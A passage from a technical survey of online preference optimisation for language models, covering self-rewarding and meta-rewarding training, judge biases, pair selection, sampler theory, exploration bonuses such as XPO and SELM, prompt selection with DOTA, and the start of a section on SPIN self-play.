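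People also disagree with each other, and Liu and colleagues point out that standard DPO assumes everyone has the same preferences, which skews the model towards the majority. If 60% of annotators firmly prefer response A and 40% firmly prefer B, DPO learns a reward gap of 0.41 in favour of A, a mild preference that none of the annotators holds. MinMax-DPO, one of the remedies they describe, estimates the preferences of separate groups and picks the policy that minimises the largest regret of any group.

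A reward model trained on a limited number of human preference labels can label many new responses. Once it is trained, scoring each response takes little compute. *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) tested this on four synthetic tasks with known reward functions. With 50,000 labelled pairs, training a reward model and using it to label fresh responses beat offline DPO on all four tasks. On a task that rewards unique nouns in a 50-token text, the score rose from 12 to 33.

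A fixed reward model is still subject to distribution shift because it was trained on an earlier policy's responses. It can also inherit human biases, such as a preference for long answers.

### Language-model judges and verifiers

A prompted language model can apply almost any standard that fits in a prompt, but each label requires a full generation, often with written reasoning, and many methods average the results of several generations. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on the known biases of these judges, which include favouring responses in a particular position, longer responses or the judge's own writing, and overlooking misinformation.

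*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) uses a prompt that tells the judge to ignore the responses' order and length, but the judge may still be influenced by them. Guo and colleagues dealt with position bias more directly by asking in both orders and averaging. A judge's scores also vary when it grades the same text repeatedly. When Ye and Benton had Claude Opus 4.1 do this with a story, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100.

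An automatic verifier compares an answer with a known solution or runs code against tests. It is cheap and usually accurate, and Iterative RPO uses one to build its pairs. But it only works where someone can write the check in advance. Ye and Benton list alignment research, diplomacy and moral philosophy among the important tasks that lack such a check. A verifier can also reward a correct answer reached by bad reasoning, or reject a correct answer in unexpected notation.

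### Self-rewarding language models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, removed the separate annotator. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, a model wrote evaluations of existing responses, and they kept those whose scores ranked the responses as people had. Each round then went as follows:

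1. A fixed Llama 2 chat model writes new prompts.
2. The current policy writes four responses to each.
3. The same policy judges every response three times, and the average is its score.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a pair, unless their scores are equal.
5. DPO trains the policy on these pairs, and the new policy starts the next round.

The judging prompt awards up to five points cumulatively. A response earns the first for relevance, the second for addressing a substantial part of the question, and the third for answering its basic elements usefully. The fourth is for a clear, well-organised and comprehensive answer written from an AI assistant's perspective, and the fifth is for an expert answer that fits the question perfectly. The policy writes a justification of up to 100 words and then the score.

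The prompt's wording matters a great deal. A model without the judging examples agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs with this additive prompt, but on only 26.6% with a prompt that described the five scores as separate quality levels. The second figure is below chance, probably because tied scores counted as failures.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Agreement with human rankings | Average response length |
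|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| After one DPO round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| After two DPO rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The policy improved at both writing and judging, but most of the improvement in judging came from the human-based examples, which raised agreement by 13.6 points. The two rounds of self-training added another 3 points. Responses more than doubled in length, which may have raised the win rates, since these were not corrected for length. In blind comparisons on 50 prompts, the researchers themselves also preferred the later models, but length could have influenced them too.

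The loop also had some outside help from Claude 2, which compared checkpoints to decide when to stop training. Gains in maths and reasoning were small, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) responds to this weakness by having the model judge individual reasoning steps.

### Training the judge as well

Self-rewarding training improves the judge only as a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) trains the judge directly by having the same model act as a meta-judge that compares its own judgements.

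For each prompt, Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes seven responses and scores each one 11 times. The judge is trained on judgements of the response whose scores vary most. The meta-judge compares these judgements in pairs, in both orders, and picks the more accurate one. An Elo calculation then ranks the judgements from these results. The best and worst judgements form a preference pair, and DPO trains on it alongside the ordinary response pairs.

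The method also controls length when it forms response pairs. It chooses the shortest response with a score near the top and rejects the longest with a score near the bottom. If the scores run from 3 to 5 and the tolerance is 10% of that range, responses scoring at least 4.8 can be chosen and those scoring at most 3.2 can be rejected.

| Round | Self-rewarding with length control | Meta-Rewarding |
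|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Meta-Rewarding had the higher length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 score in every round, but by only 0.6 points after the third, so the size of its final advantage is uncertain. Replacing the self-judge with a 34-billion-parameter reward model gave a score of just 24.6% after one round, possibly because that model favoured long responses.

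The evidence that the judge improved is mixed. After two rounds, GPT-4 agreed with 61.6% of the pairs that the Meta-Rewarding model selected, compared with 54.9% for ordinary self-rewarding. After four rounds, the figures were 64.5% and 64.4%. The judge's agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain did not last.

The meta-judge, a third role for the same model, also developed strong biases. After one round of training, it preferred the judgement with the higher score 97.7% of the time, up from 63.0%. When the scores were equal, it chose the first judgement 87.8% of the time, up from 47.8%. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7, leaving little room to separate good responses from better ones. The last two rounds trained the model only on response pairs.

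### The shrinking gap between chosen and rejected responses

As the policy improves, its worst responses improve along with its best. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that over four rounds of self-rewarding with Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between the scores GPT-4o-mini gave to chosen and rejected responses shrank ninefold.

They prove that as the model's internal representations of the two responses become more alike, so do the responses' gradients. The DPO update is the difference between these gradients, so it shrinks. Noisy labels make this worse. If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and the reward gap shrinks from 1.8 to 0.2, the share of correct labels falls from 86% to 55%. The Adam optimiser can partly compensate for small gradients, but it cannot correct labels that are nearly random.

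Their remedy draws the rejected and chosen responses from different stages of training:

1. The current model and the original SFT model each write seven responses, and the current model scores all of them.
2. The current model's best response becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring response from either model becomes the rejected one.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more responses.
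4. If the future model's best response scores higher than the chosen one, it takes its place.
5. DPO trains the current model again on the upgraded pairs.

Each round includes two DPO runs, so Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of their method with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama-3.1-8B won 29.4% of comparisons when trained with their method and 19.7% when trained with ordinary self-rewarding. On Arena-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.4 with their method and 21.5 with ordinary self-rewarding. The method restores the contrast between responses, but the labels still come from the policy itself. Old responses also become less useful as rejected examples once the policy no longer produces anything like them.

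### Labelling with the implicit reward

A DPO-trained model can label responses without a judging prompt, because its log ratio to the reference model is already a reward. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, call their version of this idea DICE. It starts with a model that has already had one DPO run on human preferences. The model writes 16 responses to each prompt and scores them by

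$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y|x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y|x)}-\alpha|y|$$

where $\pi_{t-1}$ is the current model, $\pi_{t-2}$ is the one before it and $|y|$ is the response's length in characters. The first term is large for responses that the last DPO run made much more likely. The best and worst responses form a pair, and the current model becomes the reference for the next run. Half the training pairs in the preferred recipe are old human-labelled ones, to stop the model from relying entirely on its own labels.

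The second term corrects for length. Without it, the chosen responses averaged 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues think the bias comes from human annotators who prefer longer answers. The implicit reward can also magnify this bias, because it sums a log ratio over every token, so small gains per token add up to a large one in a long response. Chen and colleagues searched for the $\alpha$ that brought the average length difference closest to zero, which left the chosen responses 21 characters shorter on average.

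| Method | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.7% | 18.2% |
| Offline DPO with refreshed reference, two rounds | 4.6% | 22.5% |
| Model prompted to judge itself, two rounds | 14.1% | 21.8% |
| DICE, one round | 19.0% | 25.1% |
| DICE, two rounds | 20.7% | 27.6% |

These length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 scores show a clear gain, but its source is less obvious. If the first DPO run reaches its optimum, its implicit reward is the reward $r$ that it learned from the human labels. As in iterative DPO with a refreshed reference, a second run on the same reward is then equivalent to a single run with $\beta$ halved, so in this ideal case self-labelling only weakens the KL penalty.

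The length correction does add something, because it is a rule from outside the model. On Zephyr, one round with neither the correction nor human pairs scored 13.3%, about the same as another round of offline DPO. Adding the correction raised the score to 18.9%, so nearly all the first-round gain on this measure depended on it. Doubling the length penalty cut the average response from 2,109 characters to 876 and lowered the score to 14.4%.

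Chen and colleagues also found that the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of 500 pairs, compared with 62.4% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. Swamy and colleagues, however, had found ordinary reward models more accurate on held-out preferences. One likely reason for the difference is that Chen and colleagues took their test pairs from DICE's training set. Each pair consisted of the responses that the implicit reward had scored highest and lowest out of 16, so the test favoured the implicit reward.

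The approach also works for images. *SAIL* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 human-labelled pairs, then had the model label its own images for three rounds. Its score on ImageReward, a learned measure of human preference, rose from 0.07 after training on the human-labelled pairs to 0.23 after the three rounds. DPO on about 800,000 human-labelled pairs reached 0.21, but it scored slightly higher than SAIL on PickScore, another learned measure of human preference.

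### Can a model confirm its own errors?

One objection to self-labelling is that it is circular. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a version in which a response's reward is its log-probability under the current policy. If that policy is also the reference and $\beta=1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. If two responses start with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the first rises to 0.69, 0.84 and 0.96 over three rounds, whether or not it is correct. This helps when the model's most likely answer is usually right, but otherwise it reinforces the model's errors.

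Zhu and colleagues tested the objection on safety prompts, using GPT-5's judgements as the reference. At the start, Llama-3.1-8B's judgements of its own answers matched GPT-5's 84.8% of the time. Three rounds of self-rewarding raised its answer quality from 89.9% to 92.2%. The researchers then flipped some of the model's correct labels.

| Correct labels flipped | Initial agreement with GPT-5 | Change in answer quality after three rounds |
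|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | +2.3 points |
| 5% | 80.6% | +0.3 points |
| 15% | 72.1% | −13.3 points |
| 80% | 17.0% | −78.3 points |

Bad labels would hurt any training, so the more informative experiment compared a judge that updated with the policy to one that stayed frozen. Both runs shared the same first round, with 72.1% initial agreement. By the third round, answer quality had fallen a further 12.8 points with the updating judge but only 0.1 with the frozen one. Most of the later decline therefore came from feedback between the policy and its judge.

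Self-rewarding can collapse without any tampering. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B started with 71.8% agreement, and its answer quality fell from 88.6% to 45.4% in three rounds. Zhu and colleagues limited the damage by weakening the part of each update that would change the model's verdicts on 16 test responses. Quality still fell to 84.4%, and this model did best with no self-rewarding rounds.

### Checking labels against something else

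CREAM (2025), a consistency-regularised form of self-rewarding, compares the current model's rankings with those from another round. According to Zhu and colleagues, the agreement between rankings sets the weights on two DPO losses, one with the labels as given and one with them reversed. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the combined loss has the same target as training on labels with 20% flipped at random, so the learned gap can't exceed 1.39. Uncertain rankings therefore move the policy less. However, a bias present in both rounds also counts as agreement, and CREAM collapsed when Zhu and colleagues chose training prompts on which the model was a poor judge.

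D2PO brings in new information by periodically collecting a small batch of trusted labels on the policy's latest responses. These labels update both the policy and a separate reward model. Between batches, the reward model labels many more responses for the policy but never trains on its own labels, so its errors don't feed back into it. The main experiments used 1,600 trusted pairs at the start, 1,000 to 4,000 more during training, and 16,000 to 64,000 pairs labelled by the reward model.

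On two synthetic tasks, D2PO reached a higher reward than online DPO with the same number of trusted labels but without the extra labels. On a third, it reached the maximum reward sooner. Singhal and colleagues also found that keeping the reward model separate from the policy helped. The trusted labels came from known reward functions, GPT-4 and a strong reward model instead of people, so the results show how to use trusted labels but not how well the method works when people disagree.

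Ye and Benton tested a similar idea with GRPO, using stronger language models in place of human experts. They repeatedly fine-tuned a weaker grader on the expert's written feedback about the policy's latest responses. For Claude Haiku 4.5, this recovered all the improvement from direct expert grading with a tenth as many expert samples, while an unmodified weak grader recovered 39%. In the creative-writing experiments, graders trained only on the expert's scores were easier to exploit than those trained on its full comments. This suggests that when experts are scarce, it helps to ask them for reasons as well as rankings.

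An outside verifier best avoids the circularity of a policy labeling its own training pairs, because the verifier's standard doesn't change with the policy. GSM8K accuracy fell slightly during Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding rounds but rose sharply with Pang and colleagues' Iterative RPO. Both used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The comparison exaggerates the verifier's advantage, since Pang and colleagues trained on GSM8K problems and Yuan and colleagues on general chat. Still, there is little reason to have the policy judge its own answers where a reliable check exists.

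## Choosing which responses to compare

Before annotation, an online or iterative method must choose which prompts to answer, which distribution to sample responses from, and which two responses to pair. A common default is to use every prompt, sample from the current policy, and pair the best response with the worst. Researchers have tried to improve on each default, with mixed results.

### Best against worst

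If a reward model scores every sample, the pair with the widest score gap is the most likely to be labeled correctly. Drawing more samples widens this gap. For normally distributed scores, the best and worst responses are on average 2.3 standard deviations apart with five samples and 5.9 apart with 400.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested whether DPO benefits from sampling more responses per prompt. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered prompts from UltraFeedback, a public set of instructions, and a reward model picked the best and worst response to each. The model's length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 score was 23.8% before training. DPO raised it to 31.9% with two samples per prompt, 45.2% with five and 46.9% with 20, but only to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. Extra samples brought no lasting improvement on three other models of similar size either.

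To find the cause, they drew 200 responses to each prompt and kept seven: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations (SD) above and below it. For each of the four models, they trained a separate policy on each of the 21 possible pairings, for a total of 84 policies. The table shows results from a repeat of the experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 responses per prompt.

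| Rejected response | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: 2 SD above mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| 2 SD below mean | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| 1 SD below mean | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| 1 SD above mean | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| 2 SD above mean | 28.4% | not applicable |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the rejected response should score two standard deviations below the mean. In a normal distribution, that is roughly the ninth-worst of 400 responses, so a small change in the choice of rejected response added 7 points. But when the highest-scoring response was chosen, rejecting any response between the mean and two standard deviations below it gave nearly the same result. A safer conclusion is that the rejected response should not be the very worst and should score clearly below the chosen one.

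They argue that a very large difference in reward saturates the sigmoid in the DPO loss, which weakens the training signal. This explanation is incomplete because the loss uses the policy's implicit rewards, not the reward model's scores. At the start of training, the implicit rewards are zero for every pair, however far apart the scores are. More plausibly, the worst of 400 responses is often broken in some obvious way, so the policy quickly learns to separate it from a good response, and the gradient fades before the policy has learned much about ordinary differences in quality. This fits the results of Xiao and colleagues, in which best-against-worst pairs produced the lowest training loss of the six pairings they tracked.

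It also fits Tang and colleagues' finding that offline pairs work better when they include a response from the SFT model. A response that the policy gives once in 400 attempts is not a typical mistake, so making it rarer changes the policy's behavior little.

For practical use, Xiao and colleagues propose taking the highest-scoring of all $n$ samples as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring of five random samples as the rejected one. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for a response two standard deviations below the mean. In a normal distribution, it is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below, but judging by the table, the difference seems to hardly matter. Under this rule, all four models improved as $n$ rose from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 100.

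With 400 samples and the better choice of rejected response, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 49.1%. Xiao and colleagues got 45.2% from five samples with the ordinary rule, and an earlier published run with five samples got 48.2%. Generating 80 times as many responses therefore raised the score by 0.9 to 3.9 points. The chosen response improves slowly because the expected maximum rises from 1.2 standard deviations above the mean with five samples to 2.7 with 200 and only 3.0 with 400.

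### How the sampler affects convergence

All these pairs come from the policy's own distribution. Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, ask whether another distribution would let DPO learn faster. They study a simplified setting with a finite list of responses, one trainable parameter for each, rewards between 0 and 1, and Bradley–Terry preferences. They also assume exact gradients, as if every step used unlimited labels. The error on a pair is the difference between its true and implicit reward gaps:

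$$\delta(y,y') = \big(r(y)-r(y')\big) - \big(\hat r_\theta(y)-\hat r_\theta(y')\big)$$

If both responses are sampled uniformly from the whole list, the error after $T$ steps is at most $0.588^T$. This is linear convergence, in which each step removes a fixed fraction of the error. Shi and colleagues also give an example with three responses in which uniform sampling cannot converge faster than linearly. With their mixed sampler, the bound is $0.611^{2^T-1}$. This is quadratic convergence, in which the number of correct digits roughly doubles at each step. After five steps, the bound is about 0.07 for uniform sampling and about 0.0000002 for the mixed sampler.

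The difference comes from the slope of the sigmoid, $\sigma'$. The DPO gradient on a pair is proportional to the gap between the true and modelled preference probabilities. This gap is about $\sigma'(g)\,\delta$ when $\delta$, the error in the modelled reward gap, is small and $g$ is the true reward gap. The slope is 0.25 for tied responses and 0.20 for a reward gap of 1, so uniform sampling corrects pairs with unequal rewards more slowly than ties, and no single learning rate is exactly right for both.

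Sampling each pair in proportion to $1/\sigma'(g)$ cancels the difference. One step with the right learning rate then removes the whole first-order error on every pair, leaving a remainder proportional to $\delta^2$. The required weights have a convenient form:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(g)} = 2 + e^{g} + e^{-g}$$

Uniformly drawn pairs supply the constant 2. For the other two terms, the sampler draws one response with probability proportional to $e^{r}$ and another with probability proportional to $e^{-r}$, so the first tends to be good and the second bad. Since the true rewards are unknown, the practical version uses the policy's implicit rewards.

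The correction is mild, since a pair with a gap of 1 should appear only 27% more often than a tie. Best-against-worst sampling resembles the good-and-bad half of this mixture, but it favors extreme responses much more strongly and usually leaves out the ordinary pairs. Xiao and colleagues' results with large samples are consistent with that being a mistake, although the theory is about training speed and their experiments measured the final model's quality.

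Gradients are noisy in any real run, which weakens the guarantee to linear convergence down to an error of about 14 times the noise scale. Shi and colleagues do not prove that uniform sampling does worse in this case, though it did in their simulations.

### Mixed sampling in a language model

Nobody can sample uniformly from all possible texts, and most of them would be gibberish. Shi and colleagues therefore build the sampler around the current policy. Some pairs contain two ordinary samples from $\pi_\theta$. In the others, the two responses come from

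$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_\theta^{3/2}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{-1/2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \pi_2 \propto \pi_\theta^{1/2}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1/2}$$

The first distribution goes beyond the current policy in the direction training has taken it, and the second lies halfway between the current policy and the reference model. For the pair in the first worked example, with log ratios of +2 and −1, the first distribution multiplies the policy's odds in favour of the chosen response by 4.5 and the second divides them by 4.5. To approximate these distributions, the sampler combines the two models' scores for each next token, for instance 1.5 times the policy's minus 0.5 times the reference model's, so each sample requires running both models.

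Existing methods fit into the same scheme. Offline DPO on pairs from the reference model and online DPO on pairs from the policy both correspond to uniform sampling, but around different centres. Xiong and colleagues pair a new response with one from the initial model, which corresponds to the second half of the mixture. Kim and colleagues' two-round sampler also mixes two distributions, but to improve coverage.

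Shi and colleagues trained for three rounds on two prompt sets. They used the same reward model for both the labels and the final scores. The table gives win rates against the reference model on test prompts.

| Sampler | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| Current policy | 78.3% | 83.5% |
| One response from each | 78.7% | 82.1% |
| Mixed sampler | 80.7% | 84.4% |

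The mixed sampler beats offline-style sampling by 7.4 points on the first set and 5.4 on the second, but most of that gain comes from on-policy sampling alone. The mixed sampler beats on-policy sampling by only 2.4 points on the first set and 0.9 on the second, where its standard deviation over three seeds is 1.7. After two rounds, its lead over on-policy sampling was less than a point on both sets. Shi and colleagues did not run standard benchmarks and acknowledge that reward-model scores are not enough. The theory is neat, but the case for mixed sampling in language models is still weak.

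### Rewarding exploration

A sampler centred on the policy still rarely finds responses to which the policy gives almost no probability. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that online DPO can fail for this reason even with only two possible responses. For a small enough $\beta$, there is a reference model for which, with constant probability, every policy in the first $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds falls short of the optimum by at least 1/8. At $\beta=0.01$, the value Lanchantin and colleagues use in their chat runs, this is about 134,000 rounds, with one pair per round. This is a worst case, but it means that fresh data alone cannot guarantee progress.

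Their remedy, XPO, adds a term to the loss that encourages exploration. In each round, XPO takes one response from the current policy and another, $\tilde y$, from the reference model. An annotator labels the pair, and the next policy minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{XPO}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i})-\hat r_\theta(x_i,y_{l,i})\big) \;+\; \alpha\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y_i|x_i)$$

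over all the pairs so far. The first sum is the DPO loss. The second penalises the policy for giving high probability to the reference model's responses, whether they won or lost. Since probabilities sum to one, whatever these responses lose goes to others, including some that have never appeared in a pair.

Song and colleagues' counterexample shows how the two terms interact. Suppose the reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and the data contain only comparisons of the first two, which are equally good. Changing the probabilities to 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20 leaves the DPO loss unchanged, because it depends only on the difference between the first two. The bonus term falls by $0.20\alpha$ per pair, so the new policy has a lower XPO loss. The third response now appears ten times as often, and annotators soon compare it with the others. If it loses to the first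 at $\beta=0.1$, the DPO loss on that pair is 0.83, compared with 0.69 under the reference model, and training pushes the third response's probability back down. HyPO addresses the same weakness by instead penalising any move towards the unseen response.

This strategy is known as optimism in the face of uncertainty. A learner acts as though untested options are good, and either gains a high reward or learns that they are bad. In DPO's closed-form solution, a response's reward equals the optimal policy's implicit reward plus $\beta\log Z(x)$, the highest value of the RLHF objective that any policy can reach on the prompt. If the reward of a familiar response stays fixed, lowering its probability must raise $\beta\log Z(x)$, which amounts to assuming that better responses exist elsewhere.

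### What the guarantee covers

Xie and colleagues prove that after $T$ pairs the best policy found falls short of the optimum by at most about

$$(V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log|\Pi|}{T}}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ bounds the rewards, $V_{\max}$ bounds the implicit rewards, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration, which must include the ideal one. The formula leaves out constants and some logarithms. The important quantity is the coverability coefficient, $C_{\text{cov}}$, which measures how well the best possible data distribution would cover all the policies, regardless of what the reference model covers. With two responses, it is at most 2, because a distribution that gives each response probability 1/2 covers every policy. XPO therefore avoids the exponential dependence on $1/\beta$ that can make online DPO fail.

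For free text, $C_{\text{cov}}$ could still be very large unless the policies under consideration resemble one another. The proof also assumes that each round finds the exact minimum of the loss. The bonus makes the loss non-convex, and Xie and colleagues expect the minimum to become harder to find as $\beta$ shrinks.

A policy trained by gradient descent may explore much less than one that exactly minimizes the loss. With one parameter per response, a gradient step on the bonus lowers the parameter for $\tilde y$ and raises every other parameter in proportion to its response's current probability, so the parameter for a response with a probability of one in a million hardly changes. In a neural network, shared features can raise that response's probability further, but they can equally raise the probability of bad responses that resemble it.

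Xie and colleagues also show that if both responses in a pair come from the current policy, the algorithm can fail to explore at small $\beta$, even when the reference model has good coverage. Their guarantee allows the second response to come from other fixed sources or from a mixture of past policies.

### SELM, VPO and the measured gains

Two other groups arrived at similar methods at the same time. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, start from a reward model. Many reward functions fit a limited set of comparisons equally well, and their method, SELM, prefers one whose highest reward is large. Substituting DPO's implicit reward turns this preference into

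$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

which is nearly the same as XPO's loss. The main practical difference is that SELM refreshes the reference model every round. It therefore pushes the policy away from its own most recent responses, while XPO's experiments pushed it away from those of the initial model. SELM also keeps some offline data, by ranking each new response together with the two in an existing pair and training on the best and worst of the three.

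Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, build the optimism into reward fitting. Their method, VPO, biases the fitted reward towards the responses that lead to the highest value. For offline data, they reverse the sign of this bias, because no new labels will arrive to correct an overestimate. They report improvements from both versions on summarisation and ARC-Challenge. According to Xie and colleagues, VPO's theoretical guarantee covers only linear models and depends exponentially on the KL regularisation parameter, a dependence that XPO's guarantee avoids.

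The sign matters because DPO already tends to lower the probability of the reference model's responses. Pang and colleagues' NLL term counteracts this decline, while the exploration bonus adds to it. Adding to the decline makes sense only if new labels arrive soon enough to reveal the policy's mistakes.

The table compares each bonus with iterative DPO under the same conditions after three rounds, using length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0.

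| Method and starting model | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|
| XPO, Llama-3-8B after SFT | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| SELM, Zephyr-7B after SFT | 22.2% | 24.3% |
| SELM, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 33.2% | 34.7% |

The gains are between 1.5 and 2.1 points. Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can move win rates by 3 to 4 points, so none of these gains is convincing alone. Three gains in the same direction, from two independent groups, are weak evidence that the bonus helps. Running the experiments with many seeds would be a better test.

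XPO also gained 2.3 points on Arena-Hard, and its GSM8K score was 76.0%, compared with 72.9% for iterative DPO and 73.5% for the starting model. SELM's average over six academic benchmarks rose by half a point or less. Zhang and colleagues tuned their iterative DPO baseline with a broad search and reused its settings for SELM. This makes the comparison fairer, though SELM had an extra coefficient, $\alpha$, to tune. Very small values of $\alpha$ made no difference, and large ones made the policy too optimistic to improve much.

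Training on the best and worst of eight samples is a simpler form of exploration and does about as well as XPO. In Xie and colleagues' evaluation, Dong and colleagues' *RLHF Workflow* model, which was trained this way, scored 31.7% on AlpacaEval and 23.1 on Arena-Hard. XPO scored 29.4% and 27.2 with a quarter as many responses. Its exploration bonus is therefore most useful when generating responses takes a lot of compute.

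### Spending labels where they are informative

Exploration changes which responses are available to label, while active learning chooses which pairs from an unlabelled pool to send to the annotator. Active learning is most useful when people do the labelling, because generating a pair costs far less than paying an expert to read it.

One simple rule is to pick the pairs whose outcome is hardest for the model to predict. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if one response has a predicted probability $p$ of winning, a label's information about the reward gap is proportional to $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 for an even pair and about 0.01 for a pair at 99%, so a label on the even pair is about 25 times as informative.

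The rule doesn't distinguish between two reasons for a prediction of 50%. The model may have too little evidence to tell which response is better, or it may have good evidence that they are equal, in which case a label is wasted. To tell these cases apart, one can train several reward models and check whether their predictions differ. If half the models give the first response a 90% chance and the other half give it 10%, the average is 50%, and one label provides about 0.53 bits of information about which half is right. If every model predicts 50%, a label provides no such information.

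Zhang and colleagues point to an earlier system by Dwaracherla and colleagues that used such an ensemble to guide exploration. However, fitting several reward models takes a lot of computation, and that system did not update the language model itself. XPO and SELM avoid this computation by never estimating uncertainty explicitly, so they cannot identify which pair is most worth labeling.

### Choosing prompts before generating

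When a reward model does the labelling, labels are cheap, and most of the expense lies in generation and training. Choosing among finished pairs saves only training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, introduce DOTA, which selects prompts before the policy answers them. It values a pair by its preference perplexity:

$$\text{PFP} = \log\pi_\theta(y_l|x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)$$

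The score is high when the policy finds the rejected response more likely than the chosen one. It costs nothing extra, because the policy computes both probabilities while generating. DOTA then works as follows:

1. The policy answers a random 3% of the prompts. DOTA uses the resulting pairs to train an embedding model, which turns text into vectors, so that each prompt's vector is close to that of its full preference pair.
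2. A clustering algorithm groups all the prompts by these vectors, into 125 clusters for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.
3. DOTA picks the cluster with the highest sum of average PFP and an exploration bonus, which is larger for clusters it has rarely tried. The policy answers some prompts from that cluster, a reward model labels the pairs, and DOTA updates the cluster's score.
4. Once DOTA has pairs for 30% of the prompts, DPO trains the policy on them. The new policy becomes the reference model, and the next of three rounds begins.

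The table gives total computation in exaFLOPs ($10^{18}$ arithmetic operations) and average accuracy on nine knowledge, maths and coding benchmarks.

| Selection | Llama-3-8B: compute | Accuracy | Qwen3-4B: compute | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 19.8 | 42.4% | 11.0 | 52.9% |
| Random 30% | 5.8 | 39.3% | 3.3 | 49.4% |
| Generate all, keep top 30% by PFP | 10.8 | 42.7% | 6.5 | 52.8% |
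| DOTA | 6.0 | 42.8% | 3.4 | 52.6% |

DOTA matches the accuracy of training on all prompts with less than a third of the computation. The saving comes from using fewer prompts, since random selection uses slightly less computation than DOTA, but random selection also loses 3 points of accuracy. The exploration bonus helps too, since always choosing the cluster with the highest average PFP gave only 40.9% on Llama-3-8B.

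The contribution of the 3% warm-up is less clear. In one comparison, the figures for an embedding model without the warm-up are identical to those for random selection on all three models tested, which suggests a copying error. In a separate test on open-ended tasks, Llama scores 60.4% without the warm-up, 61.9% with it, and 57.2% with random selection.

The theory behind PFP is also weaker than the results. Zhang and colleagues argue that a pair with a higher PFP produces a larger gradient when the policy stays close to its reference. But the size of a quantity does not determine the size of its gradient. With one parameter per response, for example, the gradient of PFP has the same length for every pair. PFP is better understood as a rule of thumb for finding pairs that the policy ranks incorrectly.

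PFP has two likely biases. Length affects it strongly because it sums log-probabilities over whole responses. If every token has a log-probability of −0.5, a pair with a 300-token chosen response and a 200-token rejected one has a PFP of 50, and swapping the labels makes it −50. Selecting for high PFP could therefore favour pairs in which the longer response won. It is also likely to favour mislabelled pairs, because PFP is high when the policy disagrees with the label. If the policy ranks 80% of pairs correctly and the annotator independently mislabels 10%, then 31% of the pairs on which they disagree are mislabelled. Even with labels from a weaker reward model, though, DOTA still beat random selection on open-ended tasks with Llama-3-8B, by 59.7% to 56.3%.

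## Self-play: training against earlier versions of the model

In self-play, a model trains against a recent copy of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. Self-play can let a language model learn more from example answers without an annotator, and train on preferences that no reward function can represent.

### SPIN: demonstrations against the model's own answers

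Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced SPIN, which reuses the SFT demonstrations. In each round, the current model $\pi_t$ answers the prompts in the SFT dataset. The demonstration becomes the chosen response and the model's answer becomes the rejected one, so nobody has to compare them. The next model minimises

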